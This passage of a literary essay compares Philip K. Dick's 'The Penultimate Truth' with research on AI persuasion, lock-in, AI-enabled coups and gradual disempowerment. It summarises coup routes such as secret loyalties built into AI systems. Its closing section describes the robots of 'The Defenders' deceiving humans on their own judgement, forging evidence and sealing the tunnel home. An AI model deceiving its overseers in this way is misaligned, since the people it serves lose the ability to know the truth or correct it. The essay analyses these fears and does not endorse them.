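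The novelist Jonathan Lethem recommended the book in January 2017 for a National Book Critics Circle series on resistance literature. He read what the characters discover on the surface as a metaphor for how people live inside "the simulated 'necessity' of the inequities we both suffer and perpetrate". In the novel, the war makes those inequities seem necessary.

Lethem's reading also accounts for the final conversation. Without the war as an excuse, Adams needs another reason why the tankers had to stay below while he lived on an estate, and he can use radiation. The phrase "both suffer and perpetrate" applies to Nicholas as well as to Adams, because Nicholas has spent fifteen years in a tank and is the one who thinks of the radiation excuse.

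## How well does the novel fit AI-enabled deception and lock-in?

Most people who have compared the novel with real AI have focused on the rhetorizor. A 2023 Salon article likened it to ChatGPT because both turn a short prompt into fluent text, though the article noted that Dick's machine seems to produce only propaganda built around a metaphor. The article warned that when AI scripts the news, "an entire society can operate under a delusion", and gave the then-recent example of a Republican advertisement that used AI-made pictures of Taiwan under attack.

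The rhetorizor drafts speeches, but it doesn't decide what the tankers should believe. People choose the subject of each speech and throw out the drafts they dislike. Salon's article presents the human bureaucrats in Orwell's Ministry of Truth as some comfort, but Dick's regime has human bureaucrats too.

The education researchers Sarah W. Beck and Sarah Levine made a more modest comparison in *The Next Word* (2024), an article about teaching writing. They used Adams to illustrate the risk of relying too heavily on generative AI, since he comes to depend on a machine that gives him generic prose. Miller's Book Review also treats Adams's two typed words as a bad prompt. It describes the novel as timely in a period of deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made pictures, recordings or videos of things that never happened, but questions whether anyone needs a machine to write clichés. It notes that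 in 1883 a reviewer bored by a new novel suspected that England already had "novel-writing machines".

AI alignment and governance researchers don't seem to have written about the novel, so any comparison with their arguments is a reader's own.

### Could a machine do Adams's job?

Today's language models are good persuaders, unlike the novel's rhetorizor. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in Britain, across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the position again. Compared with people who had no such conversation, they moved 9.4 points on average toward the model's side. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would move people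 by 15.9 points.

Yancy makes speeches to people who can't answer, and in the experiment one-way messages were less persuasive than conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for the larger GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a percentage point on average.

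The models were most persuasive when instructed to offer plenty of facts and evidence, but this also made some of them less accurate. Under those instructions, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under others. Telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

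Adams works in nearly the opposite way, since his speech about a wise squirrel has hardly any facts in it. He also has an easier task, because the tankers only have to keep believing what they already believe, whereas the people in the experiment had to change their minds about a disputed policy.

Some of the same researchers later tested whether expert humans could out-persuade AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare topics they had chosen themselves. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

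The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It answered almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took 90 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought the other party had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

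On this evidence, Brose could probably do without most of his speechwriters. But the same study gives a reason to doubt that persuasion alone would keep anyone underground for thirteen years. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had gone back to their ordinary lives, with other news and other people to talk to, whereas the tankers hear from Yancy again the next day.

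Real propagandists, unlike those in the novel, have no captive audience. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. But websites and messaging services can require proof of identity, which may stop some of these AI systems from reaching the people their operators want to persuade.

The operators also have to hold people's attention. Conversations in the first debating experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes, but the researchers paid the participants, which would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Yancy's writers have neither problem, because his speeches go straight into every tank and there is nothing else to watch.

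### One screen or many

In a 2018 essay that he reposted in late 2024 as *The PKD Dystopia*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argued that people do live in Dick's future, but a much messier one than the one in the tanks. Most dystopias, he wrote, are fantasies of absolute control. Real technology companies collect enormous amounts of data, sort it with algorithms that make mistakes, and struggle to tell what people want from what somebody has manipulated them into doing. Scammers use programs to assemble fake books for sale on Amazon, and two pricing bots once bid a biology book up to more than $23 million.

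Farrell pointed out that the unreal worlds in Dick's fiction usually take in many people at once, as network television did. The internet has since broken up that shared picture, and people now choose their own mix of sources. He suspected that the worst effect of social media manipulation might be distrust rather than belief in the propaganda, because people who know that fakes are everywhere may stop trusting anything.

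*The Penultimate Truth* belongs to the age of network television. The tankers have only one channel to watch, and they all believe the false world it shows them. This makes Brose's lie powerful but fragile. If Nicholas described the surface to his tank, its residents would hear their first contrary report in fifteen years, from a man they had elected. On an open network full of invented eyewitnesses, he would be one of hundreds of people who said they had been up there, and some of the others would describe heavy fighting. His listeners might sensibly ignore them all. It is much harder to keep everyone believing one lie on such a network, but one honest witness is also less able to end it.

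AI might bring back something closer to the novel's single screen. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and that the companies behind the best models could skew public debate by deciding which positions their systems will argue for. They also think that cheap persuasion could help small charities and campaigners against richer opponents. Which of these happens depends largely on how many suppliers there are. Unlike the novel's tankers, a chatbot user who suspects one company can ask another company's model, or a neighbour who reads a different newspaper.

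Farrell returned to Dick in August 2026 in a *Financial Times* essay, written with Dan Wang, about Dick's fiction in general. In the Italian translation, *Sfuggire alla Silicon valley con Philip K. Dick*, Farrell and Wang (2026) find scheming elites at the top of every Dick novel, among them technology magnates and property developers. These elites are cunning, but they deceive themselves. They imagine that a more sinister mastermind has caught them in his plot, when the force behind events is petty and envious.

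That describes Adams rather well, since he flees a nonexistent murder campaign by Brose. Farrell and Wang also stress how badly the machines in Dick's fiction work. The rhetorizor is a good example, but the deception works despite its faults. A regime can apparently deceive its subjects with bad technology if they have nothing to compare the results with.

### Rulers who never die

The false war lasts thirteen years after the real one ends, which is not long for a dictatorship. Franco ruled Spain for nearly three times as long. People who worry about lock-in, a state in which a set of rulers, institutions or values becomes very hard to change for a very long time, usually have far longer periods in mind.

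Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the most ambitious version in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work that people do, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The argument starts from how well computers can preserve information. A constitution keeps its wording for centuries, but later judges read it differently. Error-corrected digital copies could preserve an entire AI mind, including how it would apply its instructions to unforeseen cases. An institution staffed by such AIs could consult the stored originals whenever it suspected its current staff had drifted from their purpose, and replace any that had. If the institution also held overwhelming economic and military power, no outside rival could remove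 it.

The natural objection to lock-in is that every regime so far has fallen or changed beyond recognition, including many whose founders expected them to last. Finnveden and his co-authors can answer that past regimes fell for particular reasons, many of which AI could remove. Rulers grew old and died, their heirs wanted something else, and officials disobeyed, but AI staff needn't do any of these things.

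This is a good answer, but it depends on AI reliably pursuing the goals it has been given, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. A regime that handed its affairs to slightly unreliable machines might lock in something its founders never wanted, or fail to lock in anything. The argument also addresses only what would be technically possible, not how likely anyone is to build such a regime.

In the lock-in argument, a machine that lasts for ever makes the decisions, but in Dick's novel ageing, frightened people make them. Brose is a poor match for the machine because he is old, half senile and surrounded by people who want him gone. Yancy doesn't age, but he has no aims for anyone to preserve.

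### Robots with owners

A group has to control a regime before it can lock it in. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI might help a small group gain that control. Anyone who seizes a state today needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. If AI replaced those people, the group would no longer need their cooperation.

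They described several ways it might happen. A head of state could deploy military robots that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Somebody at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later buys, and those systems might pass the loyalties on to successors they help design. A few insiders could also keep to themselves AI much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

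The leadies fit this argument better than anything else in the novel. They serve their owners, and two of them nearly kill Nicholas for climbing out of the ground. No one needs to hide this loyalty in the machinery, because the tankers who build the leadies can't see what they are used for once they leave the tank.

But Brose doesn't command all the leadies. Every Yance-man has his own, and Adams turns his against Foote's guards. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing access to powerful AI among several parties so that no small group can use it against everyone else. Sharing control helps only the people who get a share, however. The estates already have this sort of balance, and it protects landowners from one another but does nothing for the 240 million people below, who own no leadies.

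The Yance-men fit less well. The danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* is that AI removes the need for human accomplices, but Brose needs many of them. Adams can change sides because he works for the conspiracy as a speechwriter. If language models had written the speeches instead, Lantano would have had no speechwriter to recruit.

### When nobody needs the tankers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without a coup or even a plot. Governments and economies broadly serve human interests, they say, partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. Workers spend most of that money, so companies make what workers want, and states that depend on taxes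 from citizens' work have some reason to keep those citizens productive and content.

If AI did people's work better and more cheaply, strikes would lose their force, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to companies that didn't, and the winners would have more money to spend on influencing politics.

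The novel is a strange case for this theory because the rulers treat the tankers abominably, even though the tankers may well be indispensable, since they build the robots on which the estates depend. Being needed gives workers power only if they know that they are needed, and by whom. The tankers think that they are supplying an army and that stopping would mean defeat. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states have done terrible things while relying on people, but they think this reliance left those people some influence and limited how far a state could ignore basic human needs.

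Dick's rulers have to lie because they want the tankers to keep producing. Rulers with fully automatic factories wouldn't need that production, and could stop sending the broadcasts, the spare parts or the food. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the possibility that people become too poor to buy necessities because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy. It also describes a milder possibility, in which people live comfortably but have no say in anything. Runcible's tenants, with their swimming pools and locked doors, already live a version of that life.

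The theory also has no equivalent of Brose. Nicholas can learn the truth by digging upwards because somebody has hidden it from him, whereas people who lost influence through thousands of separate business decisions might know every relevant fact and still have nobody to overthrow.

The sociological objection to such accounts is that they make people too passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops they describe all make matters worse, and none provokes a backlash. He thinks people respond to what they think a technology means as well as to its effects, so the expectation of powerful AI could set off major conflict long before the AI arrives.

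Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this. They consider whether people would notice and organise, and reply that the pressures reinforce one another. In their account, voters might use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to change the law and public opinion. AI could also give states more influence over culture, making it harder for people to act together.

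That explains why resistance might fail, but not why it would always fail, and Jedlička is right that people have reversed plenty of trends in the past. Much depends on timing, because workers can stop production only while companies still need them. The tankers have had the power to strike for fifteen years without knowing it, so they illustrate Kulveit's worry better than Jedlička's hope. But Dick kept them ignorant by sealing them in, while real workers can read the news about AI and argue over it.

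### When the robots do the lying

In *The Defenders*, published eleven years before the novel, Dick made the robots themselves responsible for the deception. Americans and Russians have spent eight years underground, sending up weapons for the robots, called leadies, to use. When a leady that should be radioactive from the battlefield turns out not to be, a party of Americans goes to the surface. The leadies there insist that the visitors' suits will protect them for only fifty more minutes. At sunrise the visitors see forests and farmhouses.

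The leadies stopped the war as soon as the people had gone. The only purpose they could find for it was to give people an outside enemy to spend their hatred on. They decided to keep up the appearance of war until the hatred ran out, and to look after the cities in the meantime. Whole staffs of robots now check that each piece of news agrees with the rest and photograph models of ruins, including one of San Francisco, though the real city is intact.

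One of the visitors, a security official called Franks, supports the leadies' point by his reaction. As soon as he understands that the Russians are still deceived, he wants to hurry home and use the advantage to win, but the leadies have already melted the tunnel shut.

Dick's leadies in this story can't injure people, and Franks relies on it: "We built them so they can't lay hands on us". The leadies never break this rule, but it gives the humans no control over them, because they can still forge photographs, bluff about radiation and block the way down. This matches the fear that AI will act on its own judgement and deceive the people it is supposed to serve. The leadies' good intentions hardly make this less troubling, because they alone decide when humanity is ready for the truth, and they also supply nearly all the evidence that people could use to disagree.

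In Dick's earlier story "The Defenders", the robots, called leadies, deceive people on their own initiative. In the novel, human beings tell the lie and the leadies serve them, so the fear is of people who use AI against other people. The remedies for these two fears can conflict. More obedient leadies would have let Franks, a character in the story, go back down and restart the war, but the novel's leadies are already obedient, and they guard the estates of the people who maintain the lie.
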